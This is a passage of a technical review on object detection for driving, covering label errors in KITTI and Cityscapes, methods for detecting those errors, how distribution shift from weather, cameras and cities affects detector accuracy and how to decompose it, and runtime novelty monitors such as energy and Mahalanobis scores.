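| Outside, at least 40 pixels tall | 425 | 1,808 | 567 |
| Outside, at least 40 pixels tall, 80% agreement | 310 | 1,661 | 379 |

The researchers conclude that missing boxes are the main label fault in all four datasets. For KITTI, this is true only if the count includes the "don't care" areas. Outside those areas, misaligned boxes are more common than missing ones, and among objects at least 40 pixels tall they outnumber them by four to one. The 425 missing boxes at least that tall equal 1.3% of the original labels, compared with 55% for all missing boxes. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a 1.7-metre pedestrian is 40 pixels tall at about 30 metres.

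Some misaligned boxes are not mistakes either, because they belong to an unlabelled object beside a labelled one. Others may reflect a different but reasonable choice, such as whether to include the hidden part of a person.

The new labels omit fewer objects than the originals but are still incomplete. Experts reviewed 600 KITTI images and found that the original labels omitted 41.5% of all visible objects, including those in "don't care" areas, while the new labels omitted 11.6%. On Cityscapes, the figures were 11.1% and 3.8%. The new labels also omit some objects that the originals included. Of 711 boxes that appeared only in KITTI's original training labels, reviewers judged 501 to be valid.

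### Plain mistakes and ambiguous objects

Leaving a pedestrian in full view unlabelled is a mistake, and a detector that finds this person is right under any sensible labelling rule. Other cases depend on the rule. Bolya and colleagues ask whether annotators should label a mannequin or an action figure as a person, or the reflection of an object as that object. Similarly, everyone can see that a poster shows a person, but whether a "person" box on it is correct depends on the written rule.

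A written rule does not help when the image shows too little, as with a distant figure in poor light. This is the irreducible error described earlier, which affects annotators as well as detectors. Outside the "don't care" areas, requiring 80% agreement among annotators instead of a simple majority cuts the number of boxes counted as missing from KITTI from 4,933 to 2,577. Nearly half of these boxes are therefore for objects that a fair number of annotators would not have put in that class. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall, the stricter requirement removes only 27% of the missing boxes.

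Soft labels make it possible to score a detector on such objects without pretending that the answer is certain. Penquitt and colleagues compare the detector's class probabilities p with the annotators' q:

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|,

where the sum runs over all classes c, including background. For the object with eight votes for "pedestrian" and three for "cyclist", a detector that gives probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has a similarity of 0.78. It chose the most popular class but was much surer than the annotators. On Cityscapes, the average difference on matched boxes ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the detector. These values are approximate, because most of the detectors do not output a full set of class probabilities and the researchers had to construct one.

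### Scores and rankings after correction

The researchers tested six detectors on the old and new labels, using only new labels with at least 80% agreement. They had trained three of the detectors on each dataset's original labels. The other three are open-vocabulary detectors, which look for classes named in a text prompt and had no such training. The mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was:

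| Detector | KITTI, old labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, old labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO (open-vocabulary) | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv8-World (open-vocabulary) | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |
| OWL-ViT (open-vocabulary) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 13.8 |

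The researchers describe the rankings as largely stable. That is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where no detector moves by more than one place, but not for the driving datasets. Grounding DINO rises from fourth to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes, where RT-DETR falls from first to third.

Grounding DINO probably gains because some of the detections counted as false were of real, unlabelled objects. Small objects that the original annotators left out cannot fully explain RT-DETR's collapse on KITTI, because its score on large objects also fell, from 80.2 to 44.4. The researchers attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning the trained detectors had learned the original data too closely.

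Different labelling conventions seem at least as likely an explanation. The researchers found no written rules for KITTI's labels, so they wrote their own. When they retrained RT-DETR on the new labels, its mAP rose by 34.1 points on the new labels and fell by 44.0 on the old ones. One would expect this if the two sets of labels differ systematically, for instance in where a box should end. The drop of 51 points therefore does not measure errors that the old labels had hidden. The images were the same in both tests, so a change in labelling rules alone can look like a failure to generalize.

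### Finding label faults automatically

Relabelling a whole dataset is expensive, so researchers use detectors to choose which labels people should check. When a detector predicts a box with high confidence but no label matches it, the annotators may have missed an object, or the detection may be false.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, leave that decision to people. In their method, called Rechecked, a detector proposes boxes and a scoring program ranks those that disagree with the labels. Crowd workers then say whether each box shows a real human, rather than a poster or mannequin, and what the person is doing. The method calculates the probability that the box contains a pedestrian by multiplying the share who answer "real human" by the share who answer "walking, running or standing".

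To test Rechecked, the researchers first had people search 1,497 KITTI images for pedestrians. The images originally had 896 pedestrian labels. Among clear cases at least 25 pixels tall and outside the "don't care" areas, 97 pedestrians had no label and 109 had a badly placed one. Dividing these 206 faults by 206 + 896 gives the paper's headline figure of at least 18%.

Rechecked can only find a fault where the detector has drawn a box. With the "don't care" areas included, there were 330 clear faults of this size. YOLOX had drawn boxes on 186 of them and Cascade R-CNN on 260, so the method would miss 44% with YOLOX and 21% with Cascade R-CNN, however carefully people judged the proposals. When the researchers also counted small and uncertain pedestrians, it would miss up to 66%. The detectors rarely proposed small pedestrians because their training labels contained few of them. If annotators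 skip small pedestrians, a detector trained on their labels can learn to skip them too, and the missing labels then go unfound.

Careless checking adds label errors. When the crowd workers answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", they introduced several hundred new ones.

The other method of August 2025, from *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025), trains a network to recognise label faults by adding them to a dataset on purpose. For each label, typically with a probability of 20%, a program deletes it, changes its class or adds a false label at a random place. The network then learns to mark these faults from the image, the altered labels and an ordinary model's predictions, usually with a map of where the labels and predictions disagree.

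The network found 96% of the artificial label faults in Cityscapes, and 40% of its proposals were correct. It found 70% of the real faults, but only 6.6% of its proposals were correct (323 of 4,891). The 70% is probably too high, because the list of real faults came from the proposals of this method and one competitor. These Cityscapes labels mark pixels rather than boxes. In samples of 200 images with box labels, 35 of 85 proposals were real faults in COCO and 13 of 70 in Pascal VOC.

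Many of the wrong proposals on box labels occur because the ordinary model made a false prediction and the network treated the missing label as a fault. In one of the paper's experiments, the network did slightly better on the artificial faults when the researchers removed the camera image from the input. This suggests that the network makes these mistakes because it relies mostly on disagreement between the labels and the predictions, which does not show which of them is wrong.

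The 2026 recount made it possible to test several older methods on real faults. With Grounding DINO's boxes on KITTI, ranking the unmatched boxes by confidence worked best. At the best threshold, 57% of the proposals were real faults, and they covered 62% of all faults. These figures include the "don't care" areas, where many objects are unlabelled. For faults at least 40 pixels tall with 80% agreement, the best method was MetaDetect, which trains a second model to judge whether a box is correct. Only 36% of its proposals were real faults, so people still have to check each one.

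Even perfect checking leaves measured recall too high if the proposed labels come from the detector under test. In the example with 100 pedestrians, engineers who check that detector's unmatched boxes would add 10 labels, for a total of 90. Precision would rise to its true value of 100%, but measured recall would stay at 94%, although the detector finds only 85% of the pedestrians. A different detector can reveal some of the 10 pedestrians that are still unlabelled. Those that both detectors miss will be found only if people search the images.

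## How distribution shift causes errors, and how to measure its share

Every detector makes some errors, even on test images with perfect labels. If it makes more at night or in another city, part of the increase may come from unfamiliar input and part from a larger number of objects that were always difficult, such as distant pedestrians.

### The forms of shift

Let x be an image and y its correct boxes and classes. The training distribution is a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of image and labels. The scenes that the car meets in use follow another joint distribution, Q(x, y). Either distribution can be written as a product in two ways:

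P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, distinguishes three forms of shift by the factor that changes:

| Form | What changes | What stays the same | Road example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), how often each kind of image occurs | P(y \| x) | fog, night, a new camera |
| Label shift | P(y), how often each class occurs | P(x \| y) | a city with many more cyclists |
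| Concept shift | P(y \| x), the correct answer for a given image | P(x) | annotators start to include the rider in a bicycle's box |

Fog and darkness cause errors in two ways, though the correct answer stays the same (a pedestrian at night is still a pedestrian). Training fits the network only to images like those in the training set, so its output on other images may be wrong. Darkness also removes information from the image, which raises R*, the lowest error any detector could reach. Ferreira and colleagues also class sensor faults, such as shifted pixels and random noise, as covariate shift.

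A new camera mounted at a different height changes where objects appear in the image. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.6 metres above a flat road, the feet of a pedestrian 20 metres away appear 56 pixels below the horizon. With the camera at 1.1 metres, they appear 38.5 pixels below it. A network that had learned to estimate distance only from how far the feet appear below the horizon, using a camera at 1.6 metres, would place the pedestrian 29 metres away.

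Known classes can also appear with new attributes or in new contexts, which Ferreira and colleagues call semantic shift. Their examples are an overturned truck and people in winter clothes when the detector was trained in summer. The label list includes the right class, but the detector may have learned that trucks have wheels at the bottom. Their survey treats these cases separately because removing noise from the image or switching to a backup sensor does not help.

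A change in class frequencies causes errors on ambiguous objects. Suppose the training data has nine pedestrians for every cyclist, and a blurred figure has an appearance three times as common among cyclists as among pedestrians. The probability that it is a cyclist is then 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25, so "pedestrian" is the better answer. In a city with equal numbers of both, the probability is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. A detector that still answers "pedestrian" for such figures is wrong three times out of four.

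Concept shift mostly comes from labelling rules. In the relabelled KITTI images described earlier, for example, the correct boxes changed while the images stayed the same. In *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of roadside camera images, one box covers both a two-wheeler and its rider, while in the Indian driving dataset IDD the box usually covers only the vehicle. *BMD-45* leaves these classes out of its comparison because the scores would have been unreliable.

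A novel object, such as the deer, causes an error because it isn't on the detector's label list. A closed-set detector has a fixed list and divides its scores among the listed classes and "background", so training it on more images of those classes cannot teach it to name the deer. Engineers have to add a deer class, or use an open-vocabulary detector and include "deer" in the prompt.

### Measured drops

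The most direct recent figures for weather come from Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They then tested them on other clear BDD100K images and on ACDC, a separate dataset with fog, rain, snow and night scenes. YOLO11m, the best of the five on clear images, had these average precisions at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

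| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | Objects in the night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 2,000 |
| Pedestrian | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 829 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 57 |
| Truck | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 22 |
| Mean (mAP) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 2,908 |

At night, YOLO11m lost 54% of its clear-weather mAP, and the other four models lost between 50% and 63%. These percentages exaggerate the effect on most road users. mAP gives each class the same weight, so the 79 buses and trucks account for nearly three quarters of YOLO11m's drop at night. For cars and pedestrians alone, its mAP fell from 0.74 in clear weather to 0.53 at night.

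Pedestrian detection got worse at night almost entirely because more pedestrians were missed. Recall fell from 55% in clear weather to 36% at night, while precision hardly changed, going from 75% to 74%.

Mahin and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of the environment, but the test also switches to ACDC, a dataset with different cameras, places and annotators. This switch alone seems to have had little effect on accuracy, since the fog images also come from ACDC and mAP did not fall on them. That inference is weak if the fog scenes were easier in other ways, and they contained only 23 buses.

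A comparison within a single dataset avoids most of this problem. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set the confidence threshold of YOLOv8x on clear daytime images from BDD100K so that it would miss at most 20% of the objects in an average image. At the same threshold, the model missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold until the miss rate at night fell to 20% produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

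Some weather benchmarks are harder to interpret because they combine several changes. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses sunny BDD100K scenes for training. Its fog set mixes real foggy images with Cityscapes images that have artificial fog added, so the camera and visual style change along with the weather. Its rainy scenes are computer-generated from dry ones. A drop in performance on these sets partly reflects how realistic the artificial weather is.

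*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured detection in a new city by training StreamPETR, a detector that estimates 3D boxes from several cameras, on the Singapore part of nuScenes and testing it in Boston. It scored 10.2 mAP, compared with 16.5 for the same design trained on both cities. Both scores are very low, so the gap may not carry over to a well-trained detector.

The effect of a new camera position is easier to isolate in simulation. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, recorded the same simulated traffic with two sets of six cameras at once. One set had the positions typical of an SUV. The other was 50 centimetres lower and closer together, as on a very small car. On images from the small car, the mAP was:

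| Detector | Trained on small-car images | Trained on SUV images |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 |

StreamPETR lost two thirds of its score even though the traffic, weather and lenses were identical. Its average position error on the objects it found doubled from 0.61 to 1.22 metres. Embacher and colleagues suggest that BEVFormer is more robust because it collects image features for fixed points on a ground grid, while StreamPETR's queries learn position updates that suit only one camera arrangement.

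Moving to a different dataset changes many things at once. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same Faster R-CNN design on several datasets and tested every pairing on the classes both datasets share. The mAP over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 was:

| Training data | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K |
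|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.402 | 0.025 |
| BDD100K | 0.275 | 0.298 |

The paper's text describes the two transfers the other way round, but its column headings and abstract support this version. BDD100K includes night, rain and snow, so it exposes a detector to more varied conditions than Cityscapes does.

Chakraborty and colleagues checked whether different class names caused the losses by replacing each predicted class with the most similar name in the test set's list. This raised the BDD100K detector's score on Cityscapes by only 0.012 and the Cityscapes detector's score on BDD100K by 0.015. Most of the loss therefore has another cause, such as appearance, object size or the way annotators draw boxes.

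### Dividing a rise in error

Suppose a detector misses 2% of near pedestrians and 20% of far ones. If 70% of the pedestrians in the test set are near, the total miss rate is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%.

In a new city, half of the pedestrians are far away. If the detector still missed 2% of near pedestrians and 20% of far ones, its overall miss rate would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. But the city is also foggy, so the detector misses 30% of far pedestrians, and its overall miss rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

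The total has risen by 8.6 points. Part of the rise comes from the changed mix of cases and part from worse performance on far pedestrians, but the size of each part depends on which change is calculated first:

| Order of calculation | Due to the mix | Due to worse performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first (7.4% → 11% → 16%) | 3.6 points | 5.0 points |
| Performance first (7.4% → 10.4% → 16%) | 5.6 points | 3.0 points |

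The difference of 2 points arises because the two changes reinforce each other. The share of far pedestrians is 20 points higher and their miss rate is 10 points higher, and 0.2 × 10 = 2. Each calculation assigns these 2 points to whichever change comes second, so the mix accounts for 42% of the rise if it comes first and 65% if it comes second. Neither order is more correct, so either percentage means little unless the order is stated.

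Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing between the two orders by comparing performance on a third mix of cases. They call it the shared distribution, and it gives most weight to cases that are common in both the old and the new data. Let p(z) and q(z) be the shares of case z in the old and the new data, and e_P(z) and e_Q(z) the error rates on that case. The shared distribution s(z) is proportional to

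p(z) · q(z) / (p(z) + q(z)),

and the rise in error is the sum of three terms:

Σ [s(z) − p(z)] · e_P(z) + Σ s(z) · [e_Q(z) − e_P(z)] + Σ [q(z) − s(z)] · e_Q(z).

The middle term compares performance on the same mix of cases. The first term measures the change in mix from the old data to the shared distribution, and the last measures the change from there to the new data. In the example, 61% of pedestrians in the shared distribution are near and 39% are far. The three terms are 1.6, 3.9 and 3.0 points, so the change in mix accounts for about 4.7 points and worse performance for 3.9. Both values lie between those from the two simple orders.

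With only two cases, the shares can be counted. When the input is a list of many measurements, few combinations occur twice, so Cai and colleagues estimate the shared distribution with a second model:

1. Pool held-out old examples with new ones, and train a classifier to tell which set each example came from.
2. For each example, let π be the classifier's estimated probability that it came from the new set.
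3. If the two sets are equally large, weight each old example by π and each new one by 1 − π. A correction handles sets of unequal size.
4. Calculate the weighted error rate on each set, and take the differences between these and the ordinary error rates.

In the example, an ideal classifier gives a far pedestrian a π of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a near one 0.5 / 1.2 = 0.417. Far pedestrians therefore count for more in the old data, and the weighting raises the miss rate on that data from 7.4% to 9.0%.

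Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, where they could create a known shift. They trained a model on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job, but withheld each person's education, which affects employment and differs between West Virginia and Maryland. The model was right for 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland. The method correctly attributed much of this drop in accuracy to the middle term, which means that outcomes differed between the two states for people with the same recorded characteristics. After they added education to the data, a new model reached 70% in Maryland.

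In another test, a model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on all ages. The method assigned most of the loss to the last term, which covers cases that are rare or absent in the old data. When the training data included older people but too few of them, the first term was larger, and giving those people more weight in training raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. These tests support the method, but they used tables of personal data, not road images.

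The YOLO11m results of Mahin and colleagues allow a simple division by class, using the number of labelled objects and the recall for each:

| Class | Share of objects, clear | Share of objects, night | Missed, clear | Missed, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 84.7% | 68.8% | 24.1% | 39.8% |
| Pedestrian | 9.0% | 28.5% | 44.8% | 63.8% |
| Truck | 4.7% | 0.8% | 41.0% | 77.3% |
| Bus | 1.6% | 2.0% | 43.5% | 83.5% |

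The overall miss rate is 27.1% in clear weather and 47.8% at night. The night images contain a larger share of pedestrians, who are harder to detect than cars, and this change in mix explains 3.4 points of the rise. Worse performance within classes explains 17.2 points. Calculating the two effects in the reverse order changes these figures by only 0.1 points. The clear-weather miss rate would account for more than half of the misses at night. The comparison is approximate because it assumes that both tests used the same confidence threshold.

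The result also depends on how finely the cases are divided. In the near/far example, suppose the 20% miss rate for far pedestrians in the old city combines a 10% miss rate for the 80% who were fully visible and a 60% miss rate for the 20% who were partly hidden. If 40% of far pedestrians are partly hidden in the new city, the miss rate rises to 30% even if the detector misses each kind at the same rate as before. The increase that looked like worse performance due to fog would then come from another change of mix. Driving datasets often differ in such ways. *MAGneT-3D* (2026) maps where the labelled objects lie around the car in four datasets and finds large differences.

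Using the whole image as the case would remove this dependence on chosen categories, but a classifier can tell day from night almost perfectly, so π would be close to 0 for every day image and close to 1 for every night image. The two sets would then have hardly any images in common, and we couldn't compare performance on the same cases. Cai and colleagues allow recorded properties to replace the raw input. For driving, distance, visibility and class are sensible choices, as long as engineers report which ones they used.

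### Where the border is unclear

Whether a night image is shifted depends on the reference distribution, the data that researchers treat as normal. Mahin and colleagues trained their detectors only on clear daytime images from BDD100K, so every night scene is a shift for those detectors. The full BDD100K training set has about as many daytime images as images from other times of day. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, trained a model on that full set to recognise which classes of object an image contains. The model scored slightly higher on non-daytime images alone than on a mixture of both, so the change in the mix caused no drop in performance.

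Errors on rare cases that do appear in training are harder to attribute. Suppose people on crutches appear in one image in 50,000 in the training data and one in 500 near a hospital, and the detector misses half of them in both places. It then makes 100 times as many of these errors per image near the hospital. The higher frequency is a distribution shift, and it causes the increase, but each miss is still the kind of error that the detector makes on its training distribution.

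The method of Cai and colleagues does not make a sharp distinction here either. People on crutches appear in about one image in 25,000 in the shared distribution, so the method assigns nearly all of the increase to the last term, which also covers inputs that never appeared in training. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the first and last terms may not be meaningful.

New combinations of familiar features raise a similar question. A training set may contain cars by day, cars at night and cyclists by day, but no cyclists at night. In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a thesis on approving neural networks for uses such as aviation, Valentin (2022) asks whether such a combination should count as out-of-distribution if the model handles it well. Valentin proposes withholding some combinations from training and testing the model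 on them. For safety, the model's performance on that test matters more than whether the input is called out-of-distribution.

Pretraining makes it unclear which distribution to measure a shift against. Taylor and colleagues used a detector trained on COCO's everyday photographs and not fine-tuned on BDD100K. Its daytime and night test images both fall outside its training distribution, so the rise in misses at night measures the effect of shifting away from the images used to set the threshold.

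Engineers can search COCO for night streets because it is public, but they cannot search the training data of a detector pretrained on unreleased web images. Those images may include thousands of overturned trucks, or none. Without samples from the training distribution P, nobody can estimate p(z) or train a classifier to separate training data from new data.

Images from earlier stages of training can affect a detector's results even when engineers don't know what those images were. Wörmann and colleagues describe tests of pedestrian detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. General-purpose detectors trained on large, varied collections did better than specialised ones. The collections came largely from the web and surveillance cameras, and showed more poses, appearances and kinds of occlusion. Engineers can instead measure distribution shift against only the driving data from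 the last stage of training, but an image that differs from that data may still resemble images used earlier in training.

### Retraining as a test of cause

Splitting test results by condition, such as day and night, shows where a detector does worse, but not whether it does worse because the images differ from its training data. Night images could be harder for every detector, including one trained on them. To separate the two explanations, researchers can train a second detector on the new kind of data and test both on it. *2PCNet* (2023), a method for adapting daytime detectors to the night, makes this comparison with two Faster R-CNN detectors. The one trained on labelled day images sets the lower bound for performance at night, and the one trained on labelled night images sets the upper bound.

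Let A(old, new) be the score of a detector trained on old data and tested on new data, and similarly for the other combinations. The drop divides into two parts:

A(old, old) − A(old, new) = [A(new, new) − A(old, new)] + [A(old, old) − A(new, new)].

The first bracket is the loss from training on the wrong kind of data, and the second is the difference in difficulty between the two kinds. With old data from the SUV and new data from the small car, StreamPETR's mAP fell from 57.5 to 17.3, a drop of 40.2 points. The wrong training data accounts for 35.4 of those points and the harder view for 4.8, since more objects are hidden behind others when the camera is lower. With the vehicles swapped, the score fell from 52.7 to 18.3 even though the view became easier.

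The Cityscapes and BDD100K results show why the clean score alone can mislead. On Cityscapes, a detector trained on BDD100K scores 0.127 lower than one trained on Cityscapes. Its score fell by only 0.023 from BDD100K to Cityscapes because Cityscapes is the easier test, which hid most of the loss from unsuitable training data.

Taylor and colleagues report the same comparison for artificial fog in their summary of an experiment with DA-Detect, another adaptation method. Without adaptation, a detector trained on clear Cityscapes images had an mAP of 23.4 on foggy versions of Cityscapes. The reference detector, the kind usually trained on labelled images from the test conditions, reached 45.6. Artificial fog leaves the streets and road users unchanged, so the 22-point gap is fairly good evidence that unfamiliar appearance caused the errors.

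The test is fair only if both detectors are trained on the same amount of data. In the experiment by Qian and colleagues, the detector trained on both cities had 28,130 samples, while the one trained only on Singapore had 12,435. Part of the first detector's 6.3-point lead could therefore come from the extra data, regardless of which city it came from.

Two other results from the same paper suggest that the city does matter. Without generated training images, the mAP in Boston was 10.2. Adding Singapore-style images generated by CityGen, the paper's method, raised it to 11.2, while adding Boston-style images raised it to 13.1, a gain of 2.9 points. Repeating the Boston-style training with only a fifth of the real data lowered the mAP by 1.9 points. Five times as much real Singapore data therefore improved the mAP less than adding Boston-style images did, although the generated images may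 have made up for some of the missing data.

Xu trained detectors on five sets of 40,000 BDD100K images each and tested them only on night images. The number of night images in the training sets ranged from 0 to 20,000. Because the sets were the same size, a difference in score between the detectors cannot come from the number of training images, though it could still come from how varied the images are.

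Variety in the training data can matter a great deal. On *BMD-45*'s roadside images, a detector trained on the older dataset UA-DETRAC had an mAP of 0.336, compared with 0.838 for the same design trained on *BMD-45*. UA-DETRAC has 1.21 million boxes but only about 8,200 different vehicles, because it follows each one through many video frames. The lower score therefore reflects both unfamiliar traffic and too few different vehicles. Adding more frames of the same vehicles would have been a poor test of whether extra old data helps.

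If adding artificial training data improves results only slightly, distribution shift may still be causing the errors. *Object Style Diffusion for Generalized Object Detection in Urban Scene* (2024) added generated images to sunny daytime training data. Generated fog images raised the mAP on foggy scenes from 32.0 to 35.0, while generated night images raised the mAP on night scenes only from 31.8 to 32.6. Night scenes may be hard for any detector, or the generated night images may not look enough like real ones. Telling which explanation is right would require training on real night images.

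Retraining is less conclusive about individual errors. If a detector trained on daytime images misses a pedestrian at night and one trained on nighttime images finds that person, the difference may be due to chance. In the KITTI experiment described earlier, training the same network three times on the same images changed which pedestrians it missed. To attribute a single miss to shift, engineers would have to train several detectors on each kind of data and compare how often each group finds the person.

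## Telling the two apart on a single input

Engineers can find out how much of an object detector's error comes from distribution shift by comparing test sets or retraining the detector, but not while the car is driving. A runtime monitor estimates during driving whether the detector's output is reliable, using only the current input, the network's internal values and its output. One kind of monitor, a novelty detector, flags inputs unlike the training data. Another, a failure predictor, flags inputs on which the object detector is likely to be wrong, even if they resemble the training data.

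### Four cases

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The detector finds a car ahead in daylight. | The detector misses the pedestrian by the parked van. |
| Unfamiliar input | A detector trained only in clear weather finds a car in fog. | The detector labels the deer a cyclist. |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the car in fog and the deer, and a perfect failure predictor would flag the missed pedestrian and the deer. The car in fog is a realistic case, because YOLO11m had the same average precision for cars in fog as in clear weather in the weather test described earlier.

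An image classifier gives one answer per image, so each image belongs in one cell of the table. But a driving frame can belong in several cells, for instance if the detector finds three cars, misses a pedestrian and mislabels a deer, so a flag on the whole frame does not show which object is affected.

Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

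D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct answer. They call the task of flagging everything else out-of-model-scope detection. The scope belongs to one particular network, so retraining the network changes which inputs a perfect monitor should flag. Whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the training data.

*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (Lust and Condurache, 2020) describes where errors lie in a classifier's feature space, which consists of the numbers the network computes before its answer. Errors on familiar inputs typically lie close to the boundary between two classes, because the boundary is slightly misplaced or noise has shifted the input. OOD inputs lie outside the region that the training data covers, which can be far from any boundary. A monitor can therefore measure closeness to a boundary or distance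 from the training data, and the two measurements can give different results.

### How novelty detectors score an input

Many novelty detectors reuse numbers that the network computes anyway. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j).

The simplest novelty score is the network's highest class probability, where a low value suggests that the input is novel. This assumes that a network gives no class a high probability when an input is unlike its training data, which is often false. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

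Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, instead use the energy

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j),

which is low when at least one logit is high. They treat high energy as a sign of novelty. Suppose a classifier has three classes and receives a cyclist and a deer:

| Object | Vehicle logit | Cyclist logit | Pedestrian logit | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
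| Cyclist | 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.997 | −9.0 |
| Deer | −3 | 5 | −1 | 0.997 | −5.0 |

Each of the deer's logits is 4 lower than the cyclist's corresponding logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the highest probability is the same for both, but the energies differ. Liu and colleagues report a similar case from a real classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. A photograph like those in the training set had a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number had 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

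They then set each score's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, an average of 51% also passed with softmax and 33% with energy. But on two of the six sets, softmax ranked familiar images above unfamiliar ones more reliably than energy did.

The energy score relies on energy reflecting how rare an input is under the training distribution, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing its loss.

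Other novelty detectors measure distance in feature space. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely each feature normally varies. If φ(x) is the list of features for an input, μ_c the average for class c and Σ the covariance matrix, the squared distance is

d_c²(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

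The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the cyclist average by 2 in only one feature has a distance of 1 if it is the first feature, which is ordinary, and 4 if it is the second, which is suspicious. The full method also changes the image slightly to bring it closer to the nearest class, and combines the distances from several layers of the network.

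This distance assumes that each class's features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that all classes share the same covariance (*MahaVar*, 2026). How well the assumption holds depends on the network. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) removed the features' main directions of variation and examined the remainder. For two of the transformers they tested, the remainder was close to Gaussian within each class. For another transformer and the convolutional networks, extreme values were much more common.

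All three scores face a more basic objection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that training a network to tell known classes apart does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from anything else. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The features of cats and dogs overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Similarly, features that separate cyclists from pedestrians may not separate either from a deer.

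High uncertainty is also common on familiar images. For example, some ImageNet images show objects from several of the dataset's classes. Networks were much less certain about these than about other familiar images, and the AUROC for telling them from images of new classes was only about 0.6.

Larger models reduce the problem slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real novelty detector could not do. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on web data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of new classes. Existing novelty scores did considerably worse, mainly because they included features irrelevant to the kind of novelty being tested. The useful features differed from one unfamiliar set to the next, so engineers can't choose them in advance.

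### What a perfect novelty detector would miss

Better novelty scores would still miss the errors on familiar input. Guérin and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating a perfect novelty detector. They used each image's source dataset to flag every OOD image and accept the rest, then counted how many of the classifier's errors this caught.

Their brightness series, described earlier, shows how such a detector can both reject correct answers and accept errors. At the first step, the classifier's accuracy fell to 80.4%. If the brightened images count as OOD, the perfect novelty detector rejects them all, including about four correct answers for every error. If they don't, it accepts them all, including the nearly one in five that the classifier gets wrong. Either way, it accepts the 6.3% of original images that the classifier gets wrong.

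One could avoid choosing a border by calling a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a fixed limit. Guérin and colleagues consider this definition unambiguous once engineers have chosen the limit. But it depends on the classifier and applies only to sets, so engineers could use it to detect a gradual loss of accuracy over many frames but not to decide whether a single frame is OOD.

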